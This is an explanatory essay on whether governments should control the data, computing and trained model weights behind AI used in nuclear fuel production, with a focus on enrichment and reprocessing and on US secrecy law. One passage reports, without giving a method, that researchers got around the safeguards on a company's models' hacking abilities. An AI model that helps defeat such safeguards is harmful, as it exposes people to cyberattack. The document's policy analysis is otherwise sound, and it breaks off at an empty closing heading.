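# Government Control of Data and Computing for AI in Nuclear Production

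## What is nuclear production, and what does AI do in it?

Nuclear production is the making of nuclear material, reactor fuel, nuclear power or the components of nuclear weapons. Most of it is civilian and resembles other heavy industry, with mines, chemical works, pellet factories and power stations. But two of its steps can also produce the material for a bomb, so governments have kept some control over nuclear knowledge since the 1940s. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now starting to be used in this work. AI systems need data to learn from and computers to train on. Governments own some of these, restrict the export of others and leave the rest to companies. People disagree about how much of this access governments should control, and the answer depends largely on what the systems do and what they need.

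### From ore to used fuel

The chain starts at a mine. A mill turns the ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, and a conversion plant turns the yellowcake into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are forms of one element that differ in weight. Uranium-235, which reactors and weapons can use, makes up 0.7% of it, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which they cannot use on its own. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 in the gas to between 3 and 5% for most power reactors. A fabrication plant then makes the enriched uranium into ceramic pellets, fills metal rods with them and bundles the rods into fuel assemblies.

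The fuel then spends about three years in a reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *A guide*, before it goes into storage. Countries that treat used fuel as waste have what the industry calls an open fuel cycle. Countries with a closed cycle reprocess it: they separate the plutonium and the remaining uranium chemically and use them again. As of December 2020, the date of the NRC's *Stages of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, the United States had no licensed reprocessing plant. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American civilian nuclear facilities.)

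Contrary to a common misconception, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2021) notes that none of these steps by itself signals an intent to build weapons. Enrichment and reprocessing cause the most worry because the hardest step for a state seeking a bomb is collecting enough fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A state that has mastered enrichment for reactor fuel could later enrich uranium for weapons, and a reprocessing plant produces plutonium already separated from the waste. A pellet factory offers no such shortcut to weapons material. So the same tool for keeping machinery running affects costs in a pellet factory but raises security concerns in an enrichment plant.

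### Three uses of AI

He and Degtyarev (2023), in *AI and atoms*, divide the industrial uses of AI into anomaly detection, automated optimisation and automated discovery. They go on to propose that governments control the data and computers behind such systems but not the algorithms. The division is useful whether or not one accepts that proposal.

In anomaly detection, a model learns from past records what a machine's readings look like in normal operation, and raises an alarm when new readings depart from that pattern. The standard civilian example is monitoring pumps for early signs of a fault. Reactor engineers have studied such methods for decades, but most proposed AI applications at nuclear power plants were still pilots in September 2025, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear material and publishes guidance. The IAEA's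 *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* notes, however, that several plants already use AI to sort their internal defect reports by severity.

Regulators have been cautious for reasons that have little to do with whether the alarms work. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD group of mostly wealthy countries, had regulators, operators and developers discuss a hypothetical system that spots anomalies in live reactor data. The NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* names two main obstacles, which are explaining why the model raised an alarm and showing that the data behind it are representative and well kept. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and its partner agencies ran a similar exercise on two systems that analyse images or video and could be used for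 monitoring and inspection. ONR (2026) published the findings in May.

AI does the same job in the sensitive steps. An enrichment or reprocessing plant could use such a model to catch failing equipment before it stops production, and inspectors could use one to look for signs of diverted nuclear material. The IAEA reports that researchers have tested neural networks (models built from layers of simple connected units) on the material inventories of a reprocessing plant to see whether they detect irregularities that might mean someone is diverting plutonium.

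For a process with many settings, automated optimisation software predicts the results of different combinations, usually in a simulation, and picks the best. In a civilian example, planners refuelling a boiling water reactor must predict how close the new core will run to its heat limits, and their calculations are always somewhat off. A neural network trained on the plant's history can correct the error, and a plant with better predictions needs less fuel to stay within the same limits. Operators already plan reloads with a related model that predicts how much moisture the steam carries out of the reactor. Research results can look more dramatic than they are. In one study that the IAEA cites, an optimisation program found fuel arrangements that lengthened the time between refuellings by 118 and 179 days, but those arrangements also contained more fissile material.

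For the sensitive steps, He and Degtyarev expect optimisation to help design equipment and make whole production lines more efficient. They cite research on enrichment equipment published as early as 2002, so the idea long predates the current wave of AI.

Automated discovery means using AI to find something new, such as a material or a method. The main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. He and Degtyarev think this use of AI could eventually change nuclear production the most, including research on isotope separation, though in 2023 they found few applications ready for it. AI has had three years to develop since then, so their estimate of the timing now deserves less weight than their reason for concern.

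The nuclear laboratories have publicly shown more modest results. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Can AI help fast track advanced fuels for nuclear reactors?* (2025) describes a method that predicts how uranium dioxide fuel slowly deforms inside a reactor and estimates the uncertainty of the prediction. The method shortens fuel testing, a slow and costly part of getting a new fuel approved, but it does not find the new fuel. Participants in a 2023 workshop expected machine learning to select or design materials with chosen properties, but they saw missing data and companies' reluctance to share data with researchers as obstacles (Lybeck, Walker and colleagues, *4th Big Data for Nuclear Power Plants Workshop 2023*, 2024).

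In May 2026, more than 170 officials, engineers and researchers met in Jeju, Korea. The NEA's *Harnessing AI to accelerate deployment and reduce costs for nuclear energy* (2026) reports that they saw bigger challenges than developing algorithms in managing data and ensuring its quality, producing evidence that would satisfy a regulator, and fitting the tools into engineers' daily work.

### One pump, from sensor to alarm

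One example is a pump that circulates cooling water in a fuel fabrication plant. Nothing about the pump is secret, and the plant loses some production when it breaks. The published studies cover pumps at reactors and in other industries, but a project in a fuel plant would go through much the same stages.

Building a predictive maintenance model starts with records. *Short-Horizon Predictive Maintenance of Industrial Pumps Using Time-Series Features and Machine Learning* (2025), a study of pumps at a petrochemical company in Qatar, lists vibration, temperature, pressure and electrical current as the most important signals. The plant's operator keeps these readings on its own computers, along with the maintenance log that shows when the pump broke down and what the mechanics found. The operator often lacks the staff to build a model from these records, so it has to send them to an outside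 developer or have the developer work on them where they are kept.

An AI project at a nuclear plant may involve several organizations. At the Salem nuclear power station in New Jersey, the owner, PSEG, worked with Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. The partners put plant data on Microsoft's commercial cloud, and the laboratory then built a model of failure risk in its own computing environment. In related work, the laboratory combined cooling-water pump data from Salem and PSEG's Hope Creek plant, because both sites had fault data to contribute. A reactor vendor can build such models instead. Westinghouse (2025) advertises AI tools for uses that include fuel manufacturing. The tools draw on more than 75 years of nuclear and industry data, an archive no single plant can match.

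Next, the developer has to mark which stretches of the records came before a failure. The project's worst problem is that there are hardly any such stretches. Nuclear plants replace parts on a schedule, well before they wear out, and the better a plant does this, the less its records contain of the failure data a model most needs. A pump may have run for ten years with two breakdowns, each from a different cause. Other plants have had other breakdowns, but operators treat their records as proprietary, and the IAEA considers it unlikely that any one plant has enough relevant data for some applications. A new type of reactor has no operating history.

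Developers can make up for the shortage of failure data by producing failures or simulating them. A laboratory can run a pump until it breaks, but generating artificial data is cheaper. *AI-Powered Machine Learning Approaches for Fault Diagnosis in Industrial Pumps* (Alghtus, Gannan and colleagues, 2025) inserted artificial fault signals into a large pump's real sensor records because so few of its failures had been documented. *Modeling of vertical motor driven pump for simulation of a fault* built a simulation of the pump, checked it against normal operation and then simulated faults that the plant had never had. These methods help, but a simulated fault is only as accurate as the simulation, and a model may learn quirks of the simulator that real pumps don't have. The IAEA accepts artificial data for training but considers them a poor basis for the final test.

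The developer now divides the examples into three sets. The model learns from the training data. The developer uses a smaller set, the validation data, to adjust the model's design along the way, and holds back the test data until the end to measure how well the finished model does on new cases. If test examples leak into the training data, the score goes up and no longer measures performance on new cases.

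An experiment by NRC staff shows how such models are trained and tested, and why a good test score applies only to the faults included in the test. For *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring*, Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues (2025) took data from a simulator that normally trains reactor crews. One model learned normal operation from four hours of simulated full-power running. A second learned to identify six pump malfunctions from 500 short runs of each, with 80% of the examples used for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Both did well. Performance dropped when the team tried a fault outside the original six, a leak in a heat exchanger, because the seven readings they had chosen to monitor showed too little sign of it.

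The choice of score matters too. Suppose that 24 of the 8,760 hours in a year come just before a failure. A model that never raises an alarm is right 99.7% of the time and useless. Engineers therefore look at precision (P), the share of alarms that are real, and recall (R), the share of failures that the model catches, and often combine them in the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a model catches 8 of 10 failures and raises 12 alarms in doing so, recall is 80%, precision 67% and F1 about 73%.

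*Enhancing failure prediction in nuclear industry* (Mahamadou Saley, Moyaux and colleagues, 2025), by a team from a French nuclear contractor and a university in Lyon, applies this measure to real nuclear equipment. A model built from data alone reached an F1 of 56% and could predict failures three hours ahead. When the team added knowledge from documents and equipment experts about how the machine fails, the score rose to 93% and the warning time to 24 hours. This is a single case, and the size of the gain may not carry over to others. But it suggests that when there are few failures to learn from, the knowledge of the maintenance staff, who work for the operator, can be worth as much as the sensor archive.

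After a model passes its test, verification data are collected on the actual pump to confirm that the finished system meets its requirements in the real plant. (Diplomats use "verification" to mean checking a state's nuclear declarations.) The usual method is to run the model alongside the existing maintenance routine for a time and compare the two, while maintenance still follows the existing routine. The operator also holds these measurements. The regulator may never ask to see them for a cooling pump that doesn't affect safety, but for a safety-related machine it would probably want the test results, the verification record and an account of where the training data came from.

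In daily use, the model takes in new readings and a technician decides what to do about its alarms. It can run on a modest computer at the plant, even if the developer trained it in a data centre elsewhere. Many nuclear sites prefer to run it on site because they keep important systems off outside networks. As the pump ages and sensors get replaced, the readings drift away from those in the training data. The model then needs retraining, and whoever retrains it needs the operator's records again.

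### Small models and general-purpose models

The pump model is specialised, meaning that it does only one task. Alghtus and colleagues used three standard methods of this kind, all older than the current AI boom. An ordinary office computer can usually train such models on the records of one piece of equipment. Specialised models for images or whole reactor cores are larger and may need better hardware, but they also learn mainly from data in their own field.

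Large language models, the type of general-purpose model behind ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text and can then summarise, answer questions and write code on almost any subject. Almost no nuclear companies can train one from scratch, so they take a model that a technology firm has already trained and adapt it or connect it to their own documents. They therefore cannot see what the model learned from. *Past, Present, and Future Applications of AI in the Nuclear Sector* (Dudenhoeffer, 2025) found that models which generate text or images had become common in office work but remained less common in industrial facilities. Regulators use these models too. At a workshop in March 2026, regulatory bodies presented tools for writing summaries and for finding passages in regulatory documents (NEA, 2026).

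The pump model therefore needs very little computing, but it depends on records that perhaps only one company in the world has. The language model took a vast amount of computing to train, but its developer has already done that, and a fuel plant can pay to use the model by the query. To get answers about its own equipment, the plant must either send its documents to the provider's computers or run a downloadable model on its own machines. Running the model itself keeps the documents on site but requires much more powerful hardware than the pump model does.

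## Why would governments control data and computing rather than algorithms?

He and Degtyarev would not restrict algorithms because anyone can obtain the mathematical methods behind AI. They argue that these methods do little in a nuclear plant without data and computers, which governments can control. They are concerned with the production of weapons material, mainly by enrichment and reprocessing. They thought research on AI and nuclear weapons had largely ignored this stage in favour of topics such as early warning and tracking missiles and submarines.

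Written out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. AI could make the material for nuclear weapons easier to produce, including in secret.
2. Algorithms are openly available all over the world, so nobody can monitor or regulate them.
3. AI works well in a plant only with good data about the plant's machines and with advanced computing.
4. Governments can control data and computing at the point of transfer.
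5. States are the actors able to do this.
6. Therefore states should control transfers of data and computing, and leave algorithms alone.

The proposal covers training and test data, including data from peaceful production, as well as AI chips, supercomputers, cloud storage and fast broadband. He and Degtyarev would begin with the export control laws that the United States, the European Union, Russia and China already have. They would then take the matter to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose member states agree common guidelines for nuclear exports. In February 2023, however, the head of export control at Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, told them that the NSG's discussions about improving the guidelines did not include AI.

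### How well the premises hold up

The evidence that AI could make weapons material easier to produce comes mostly from other industries. He and Degtyarev cite three studies of neural networks that monitor and adjust centrifuges, two of which are about olive oil. Their closest nuclear example is the 2002 enrichment research, in which Migliavacca and colleagues used neural networks to optimise the dimensions of one part of a gas centrifuge. These examples support the modest claim that AI can help an existing plant run better. He and Degtyarev worry both that new countries will get the bomb and that nuclear-armed countries will enlarge their arsenals, but a better-run plant mostly helps countries that already have one, because a newcomer still has to build it.

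US officials have also warned that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security partly justified new rules on AI by citing an intelligence assessment of this risk. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives chemical and biological weapons as examples, not nuclear ones. A general-purpose model that could help a novice has learned mainly from general text, so locking up plant data would do little to stop it, and He and Degtyarev's proposal fits specialised models much better.

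The proposal is right that governments cannot police published methods. The standard techniques behind the pump model are decades old and available in university libraries around the world. But published data are just as hard to control, because nobody can recall plant measurements once they are on the internet. A weapons laboratory can also keep an unpublished algorithm secret as easily as it can its measurements, since both are files that can be copied in seconds. A government can control either one if few people have it so far. Plant data usually meet that condition and algorithms usually don't, so the proposal works as a rule of thumb, but it fails when an algorithm is secret or the data are public.

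The premise that AI needs both data and advanced computing holds better for data. According to He and Degtyarev, industry's fault-detection tools could readily move into nuclear production provided that data on the machines are accessible. The pump projects support this, as their developers struggled to find enough records of failures. This doesn't settle how far a determined state could substitute simulations or its own measurements. Controlling advanced computing would have less effect, since an office computer can train many specialised models. Every business buys broadband and cloud storage, so a government could hardly control them for nuclear reasons alone.

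Transfer controls also apply only when a supplier provides data or computing to someone else. By refusing an export licence, a government can stop a vendor from sending its archive of centrifuge faults to a foreign customer. This has no effect on a state that runs its own enrichment plant, collects its own readings and trains a model on site. The controls would therefore affect mainly states that need outside help.

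He and Degtyarev observe that governments lag behind industry in understanding what AI can do, which raises doubts about whether states are the right actors. Their two other recommendations partly address this. One is to build expertise. Officials and researchers would keep a shared, current list of industrial AI uses that matter for nuclear production, and bodies such as the IAEA and the NSG would set up advisory boards from industry. Without such help, a licensing officer could not tell a harmless dataset from a dangerous one.

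The other recommendation is pressure from civil society. Campaigners would try to damage the reputations of companies that ignore the risks, and would urge companies to report the end users of data, AI systems and computing that could help produce highly enriched uranium or plutonium. This might work on Amazon or IBM, which He and Degtyarev name as firms that already advertise their good works. It would probably have less effect on a specialist supplier unknown to the public, and very little on a state enterprise.

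### Trained models fall through the gap

He and Degtyarev describe training an algorithm to raise an alarm when a machine malfunctions. They are therefore calling the trained model an algorithm, so their exclusion of algorithms covers it. However, their reason for the exclusion does not apply to trained models. The method for training a fault detector is public, but a detector trained on one enrichment plant's records exists only where its developer has put it.

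A trained model differs from the method behind it because it has weights, the numbers that training produces. Weights contain much of what the model learned from measurements in the plant, though they are not data in the ordinary sense because nobody measured them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the original records or the computer that trained it. If a government strictly controlled the records and the computer but ignored weights, a developer could keep every sensor reading in the country and still email the finished model abroad.

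The United States tried to control model weights in January 2025 through the Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule. According to *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, exporters would have needed a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models to any country. Companies based in the United States and 18 allies would not have needed one for most destinations if the weights went to a secure facility, but countries under a US arms embargo could not have received them at all. The department also claimed authority over models that foreigners trained abroad on chips made with American technology. Gibson Dunn doubted that foreign developers would learn of this claim or submit to it.

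The rule exempted weights that a developer had published, as well as unpublished models that were less powerful than the best published one. Its drafters therefore agreed with He and Degtyarev that controlling what anyone can download is pointless, but they still thought some unpublished algorithms were worth controlling. The rule also applied only to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, which would take a desktop computer performing a trillion operations a second about three million years. A specialised model for an enrichment plant would have fallen far below that threshold, however sensitive the records it was trained on.

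Nobody found out whether the control worked, because the Trump administration announced two days before the 15 May 2025 compliance deadline that it would withdraw the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives two reasons, neither of which concerns whether a government can control weights. The rule would have burdened American companies, and it would have offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

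The formal repeal did not come until November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) deleted the export category for weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. The same document introduced controls on data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing to companies from embargoed countries. American policy had thus moved towards He and Degtyarev's position, controlling computing but not weights as such, though this change did not result from any test of the alternative.

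In between, the same department briefly controlled two models by a much blunter method. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order followed reports that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. It covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

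The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. It also points out that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked it. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department often uses such letters to restrict sales to particular buyers, but had never issued one this broad.

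Legal or not, the order took effect within a day, which is evidence against the view that algorithms are impossible to regulate. A government can cut off a model that a single company runs on its own computers, but not once the weights are public. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls then have to work at other chokepoints. By 2025, the website Hugging Face alone hosted more than two million public models.

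A model trained on an enrichment plant's records would probably be stored on a few machines belonging to the operator and the developer, so it would be about as easy to control as the records themselves. The simplest fix to He and Degtyarev's proposal is to give the weights of such a model the same protection as its training data. Published methods would remain unrestricted, as would the weights of a model trained on harmless pump data.

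### Why trust the state with this?

Governments have their own interests in nuclear matters. The US Department of Energy (DOE) manages the country's enriched uranium, and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) runs the weapons laboratories and plants. DOE is also a customer of the AI industry and, according to He and Degtyarev, uses a General Electric product that looks for signs of cyberattack in industrial equipment. These roles give DOE reasons to want AI suppliers to see plenty of nuclear data, or to keep its own data from competitors, whatever the effect on the spread of nuclear weapons.

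Governments themselves sometimes proliferate. He and Degtyarev count the growth of existing arsenals as proliferation, yet the United States, Russia and China, whose export laws they want to build on, all have nuclear weapons. Export laws restrain other countries' programmes, but neither they nor anything else in the proposal would stop a government from using its own data and supercomputers to produce more weapons material.

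Another danger is that regulators come to serve the industry they oversee. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, trace this problem in nuclear history to regulators who were not separate enough from the people promoting the technology. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974.

The case for government control is that only a government can refuse an export licence, declare information secret or imprison someone for passing it on. That justifies a government role where those powers are necessary, which is less than He and Degtyarev propose.

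### Companies, observers and open data

Governments could leave plant data to the operators and vendors who hold them, but these companies' commercial interests are a poor guide to which data need protecting. They do know what the data mean, and they already guard them for commercial reasons. The nuclear industry also has some experience of policing itself. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to raise safety standards. They had a strong shared motive, because a serious accident at one plant damages the whole industry. That motive is weaker for a vendor that sells sensitive data to the wrong customer, because it keeps the profit while the danger falls mostly on other people. Commercial secrecy also covers data that would be better shared. A company will guard its cooling-pump records, which could help other plants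 avoid breakdowns, as closely as anything useful to a weapons programme.

Verma and Williams argue that AI is spreading through nuclear work faster than anyone is recording it, and they want more information before anyone settles on rules. They propose an observatory modelled on an existing one for gene editing. It would survey researchers, practitioners, regulators and students around the world every year, interview some of them, and publish the results on a public website. Workshops would bring together AI experts, nuclear experts and members of the public to work out norms. For uses that companies or governments cannot disclose, Verma and Williams suggest a confidential review board that would publish only recommendations and general trends.

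An observatory could supply the list of AI uses that He and Degtyarev ask for, and it would be harder for an industry or a ministry to capture if it were independent of both. Verma and Williams designed it mainly to detect the unexpected effects of AI on safety, security and safeguards, and it seems well suited to that. But it would be a weak barrier to proliferation, because it would rely on honest answers, which the managers of a secret enrichment plant won't give, and it would have no power to stop a transfer.

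The opposite view to He and Degtyarev's is that governments should mainly release data. Most nuclear records concern pumps, valves, fuel pellets and other things with little bearing on weapons, and both the IAEA and the engineers at the 2023 workshop described a shortage of usable data. Every restriction worsens that shortage, and some of the models that don't get built as a result would have warned of a dangerous fault.

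*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that if governments restrict access to AI without offering a supervised alternative, users turn to smugglers, foreign providers and unmonitored copies, and oversight gets worse. Its example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that produced a strong model in January 2025 despite American restrictions on chips. The argument applies only partly to nuclear data. A fuel plant that cannot get shared pump records at home may well send its own to a foreign AI provider. But someone refused centrifuge data cannot download a substitute of similar quality, as they could with a language model.

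Whether a government should release or restrict data depends on which step of production the data describe. The case for release is strong for a pellet factory. Caution makes more sense for enrichment and reprocessing, because a government can release data later but cannot take them back.

### Four roles for a government

Much of this disagreement comes from treating government control as one thing. A government can have at least four roles, and an argument for one does not support the others.

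As a gatekeeper, the government uses secrecy law and export licences to decide who may receive data, computing or models, including those owned by private companies. This is the role He and Degtyarev describe.

A government decides what happens to the records and computers it owns. The Department of Energy doesn't need an export rule to keep a laboratory's data on the laboratory's computers, and it can set conditions in its contracts, as a company would.

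Governments supply data and computing to others. In the Genesis Mission, which the United States began in November 2025, the Department of Energy (DOE) combines federal data, supercomputers and AI for research.

As an examiner, a government checks whether a system is good enough for its job. Nuclear regulators have this role. The government could also keep its own test data.

These roles conflict, especially when one department has several of them. A supplier succeeds when many people use its data, while a gatekeeper may have to refuse those same people access. An examiner needs test data that developers have never seen, but a supplier in the same department may already have given them those records for training.

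## Which nuclear data can a government declare secret?

Secrecy law is stricter than export licensing because it also stops people from sharing data with their own compatriots. Nuclear secrecy began as a voluntary effort by physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts that early in the Second World War the physicists held back several papers, including one with measurements showing that graphite is an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, turned to heavy water instead and never got enough of it. Because they already knew how to make the measurement, this is an early case in which withholding data, rather than a method, may have slowed a nuclear programme.

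The United States put nuclear secrecy into law in 1946. Britain and the Netherlands have rules of their own.

### Restricted Data

The US Atomic Energy Act, which Congress rewrote in 1954, creates a legal category called Restricted Data. It covers all data concerning:

1. the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
2. the production of special nuclear material, the legal term for plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium;
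3. the use of special nuclear material to produce energy.

Lawyers describe Restricted Data as "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment someone discovers it, even if no official has ever seen it. The only exception is data that the government has removed from the category. For ordinary state secrets, an official has to decide to classify the information, which must belong to the government, come from work for the government or be under its control. Restricted Data can belong to anyone. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) gives the example of a private citizen who sketches a weapon design on a napkin, to which the government could in theory claim a right.

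Read literally, the third item covers the temperature log of every nuclear power station in the country. DOE avoids that result through its rules in *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations. DOE presumes that new information within the definition is secret until its Office of Classification makes a decision, so a company with a new result has to keep it secret until then. The office considers, among other things, whether experts already know the information, whether it would help a country or a terrorist group make nuclear material, and whether publishing it would benefit public debate or the economy. If significant doubt remains, the office must not classify the information. It also must not classify information to hide mistakes or restrain competition.

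Restricted Data has no expiry date, but the U.S. Code's *Control of Information* requires the government to continuously review the category and release whatever it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". DOE and the Defense Department must agree before data mainly about the military use of weapons is released, and the President decides if they don't. DOE reviews its classification guides, the detailed lists of what is secret, at least every five years, and anyone may propose that it release something. A leak does not legally make information public. Formerly Restricted Data, despite its name, is still secret and covers military information that the two departments have agreed to protect much like ordinary defence secrets.

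Access to Restricted Data depends on who the person is and what the work requires. A Defense Department employee or contractor can see it only if the job requires it and the department has found that access would not endanger security. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, private companies can apply for a permit to see some categories, but never weapons design or Top Secret information. The government can share Restricted Data with another country only under a formal cooperation agreement. Such an agreement can cover the production of special nuclear material, but the government may exchange weapons data only with close partners. It may help another country design weapons only if that country has already made substantial progress on its own. An AI company with an international staff would therefore have to keep many of its engineers away from a secret training set.

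Under the Act, the penalty for disclosing Restricted Data depends on the person's state of mind. The maximum is life in prison for someone who intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and ten years for someone who only has reason to believe the disclosure will have that effect. The government can also ask a court to forbid a disclosure in advance.

### Enrichment data and reprocessing data

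Under its rules, DOE presumes that details of the critical steps or components in making nuclear material are secret, while general descriptions of the same processes are open. It also presumes that information about the civilian fuel cycle is open, except for enrichment technology.

This puts the cooling pump in the fuel fabrication plant clearly outside the category. A fault detector for centrifuges, however, learns from records of how a particular design behaves at each stage and how it fails, which is the kind of detail the presumption covers. In the United States such records would probably be Restricted Data even if a private company owned the plant, so He and Degtyarev's proposal to control this training data would add little to American domestic law.

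DOE presumes that reprocessing technology is unclassified as long as it does not reveal secret production rates or stocks. Months of flow and concentration readings from a military plant could reveal them, because an analyst might use the readings to work out how much plutonium the plant had made. The same type of model could therefore be unclassified in a university laboratory but secret at a weapons site. DOE's presumptions are only starting points, and a critical step in separating plutonium could arguably be presumed either classified or unclassified. Where secrecy law does not apply, the main American control on sending the technology to foreigners is an export rule called Part 810. Stony Brook University's *Nuclear Export Controls* describes the rule as covering certain unclassified nuclear technology.

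### The Progressive case

The best-known test of the law is the government's lawsuit against *The Progressive*, a political magazine. In February 1979 the magazine asked DOE to verify the accuracy of an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. DOE officials concluded that a significant part of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

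Judge Robert Warren blocked publication the next day with a temporary order, and on 26 March he issued an injunction to last until the case ended. According to the opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the magazine argued that everything in the article was already public, that the country was not at war and that the predicted harm was guesswork. The government replied that some of the information had never appeared in print. It also argued, more broadly, that public facts can become secret when combined, if the combination is dangerous enough.

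Warren found that the article contained concepts vital to the hydrogen bomb that he could not find in public sources. The physicist Hans Bethe had said the same in a sworn statement for the government. Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought it could offer a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". Only five countries then had a hydrogen bomb. He also gave weight to Morland's skill in asking the right questions and recognising which facts mattered. As an example of such skill, he recalled that the physicist G. I. Taylor had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

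The obvious precedent went against the government. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case on three grounds: the papers were historical, the government had given no convincing reason why they threatened national security, and no specific law forbade their publication. He also reasoned that a later court could repair the damage to press freedom if he wrongly stopped the article, but nobody could repair the damage from a nuclear war that he might help bring about by wrongly allowing it. Before issuing the injunction, he gave the two sides a few hours to accept a panel of mediators, but they did not both agree.

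The ban on publication lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The government dropped the case after a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter containing the information. No higher court ruled on the case, and Judge Warren's decision does not bind other courts.

The Progressive case shows that the state can delay publication for months, but only while everyone else with the information stays silent. By suing, the government also revealed that Morland had got something important right. To avoid confirming secrets in this way, DOE's present rules forbid people with access to classified information to comment on the accuracy of published material that may contain it.

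### SILEX

The law has also covered a company's own invention. In 1992 the Australian company Silex Systems began developing SILEX, a process for enriching uranium with lasers. The American enrichment company USEC bought the rights to evaluate and develop the process in 1996. It was reputedly cheaper than using centrifuges, but it could also help a country enrich uranium for weapons.

In June 2001 the Secretary of Energy classified parts of the SILEX process as Restricted Data, although no government had commissioned the work. The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) is a few paragraphs long and does not identify the parts. A DOE official told Secrecy News that the procedure had been "non-adversarial" and that the owners would not contest it. The owners had good reason to cooperate, since secrecy also kept the process from competitors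 and they would need the government's approval to build a plant. The case is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if an owner contested a classification.

Secrecy News later called the case unique, then corrected itself. DOE's head of classification, Andrew Weston-Dawkes, remembered at least one other private technology that the department had classified, also for separating isotopes with lasers. A predecessor recalled that some of the laser fusion work at the company KMS Fusion had been considered secret in the early 1970s. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, a forerunner of DOE, told anyone developing a method of isotope separation to notify it once the method had been shown to work. It needed such a notice because a law that makes discoveries secret from the moment they are made is of little use if the government doesn't know about them. The same problem would arise today if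 a private laboratory used AI to find a better separation method.

Commercial development of SILEX laser enrichment continued after the technology was classified. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the NRC licensed General Electric-Hitachi in 2012 to build a SILEX plant in North Carolina, despite objections from the federation and other arms control groups. Wald's *Will Laser Enrichment Be the Future of Nuclear Fuel?* presents laser enrichment as a way to use the large American stock of depleted uranium left by older enrichment plants.

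DOE's rules give private inventors some protection. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify private information, and they must do so in writing and notify the public. DOE adopted these requirements in 1998 after public interest groups criticised the idea of classifying private information. DOE's *Zero-Based Regulating* (May 2026) would have made the classification rules expire after five years unless the department renewed them. DOE withdrew the measure on 9 July after critical comments, but an identical proposal was then still pending, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If the rules expired, the Act's sweeping definition would remain in force without the presumptions and procedures that now narrow it.

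### Sensitive but unclassified

Two categories below Restricted Data are unclassified, but holders still may not share them freely. The Department of Energy is responsible for one of them, Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, which concerns defence programmes. According to the department's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information*, this category includes the design of facilities that produce or use nuclear material, the security measures that protect them, and weapons information that was once Restricted Data.

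The NRC's equivalent is Safeguards Information, which covers the detailed security arrangements of the civilian plants and shipments it licenses. People need a work-related reason and a background check to see it. The IAEA uses "safeguards" differently, to mean inspections to detect the diversion of nuclear material.

Both categories can affect AI projects that involve no nuclear secrets. An inspection model that learns from camera footage might also learn where a plant's guards, locks and blind spots are. A detailed computer model of a weapons-material plant could reveal the plant's design even if the developer removed every process reading. The developer may be able to crop the images or remove the layout and still have useful training data, which is much harder with centrifuge records.

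### Are model weights secret?

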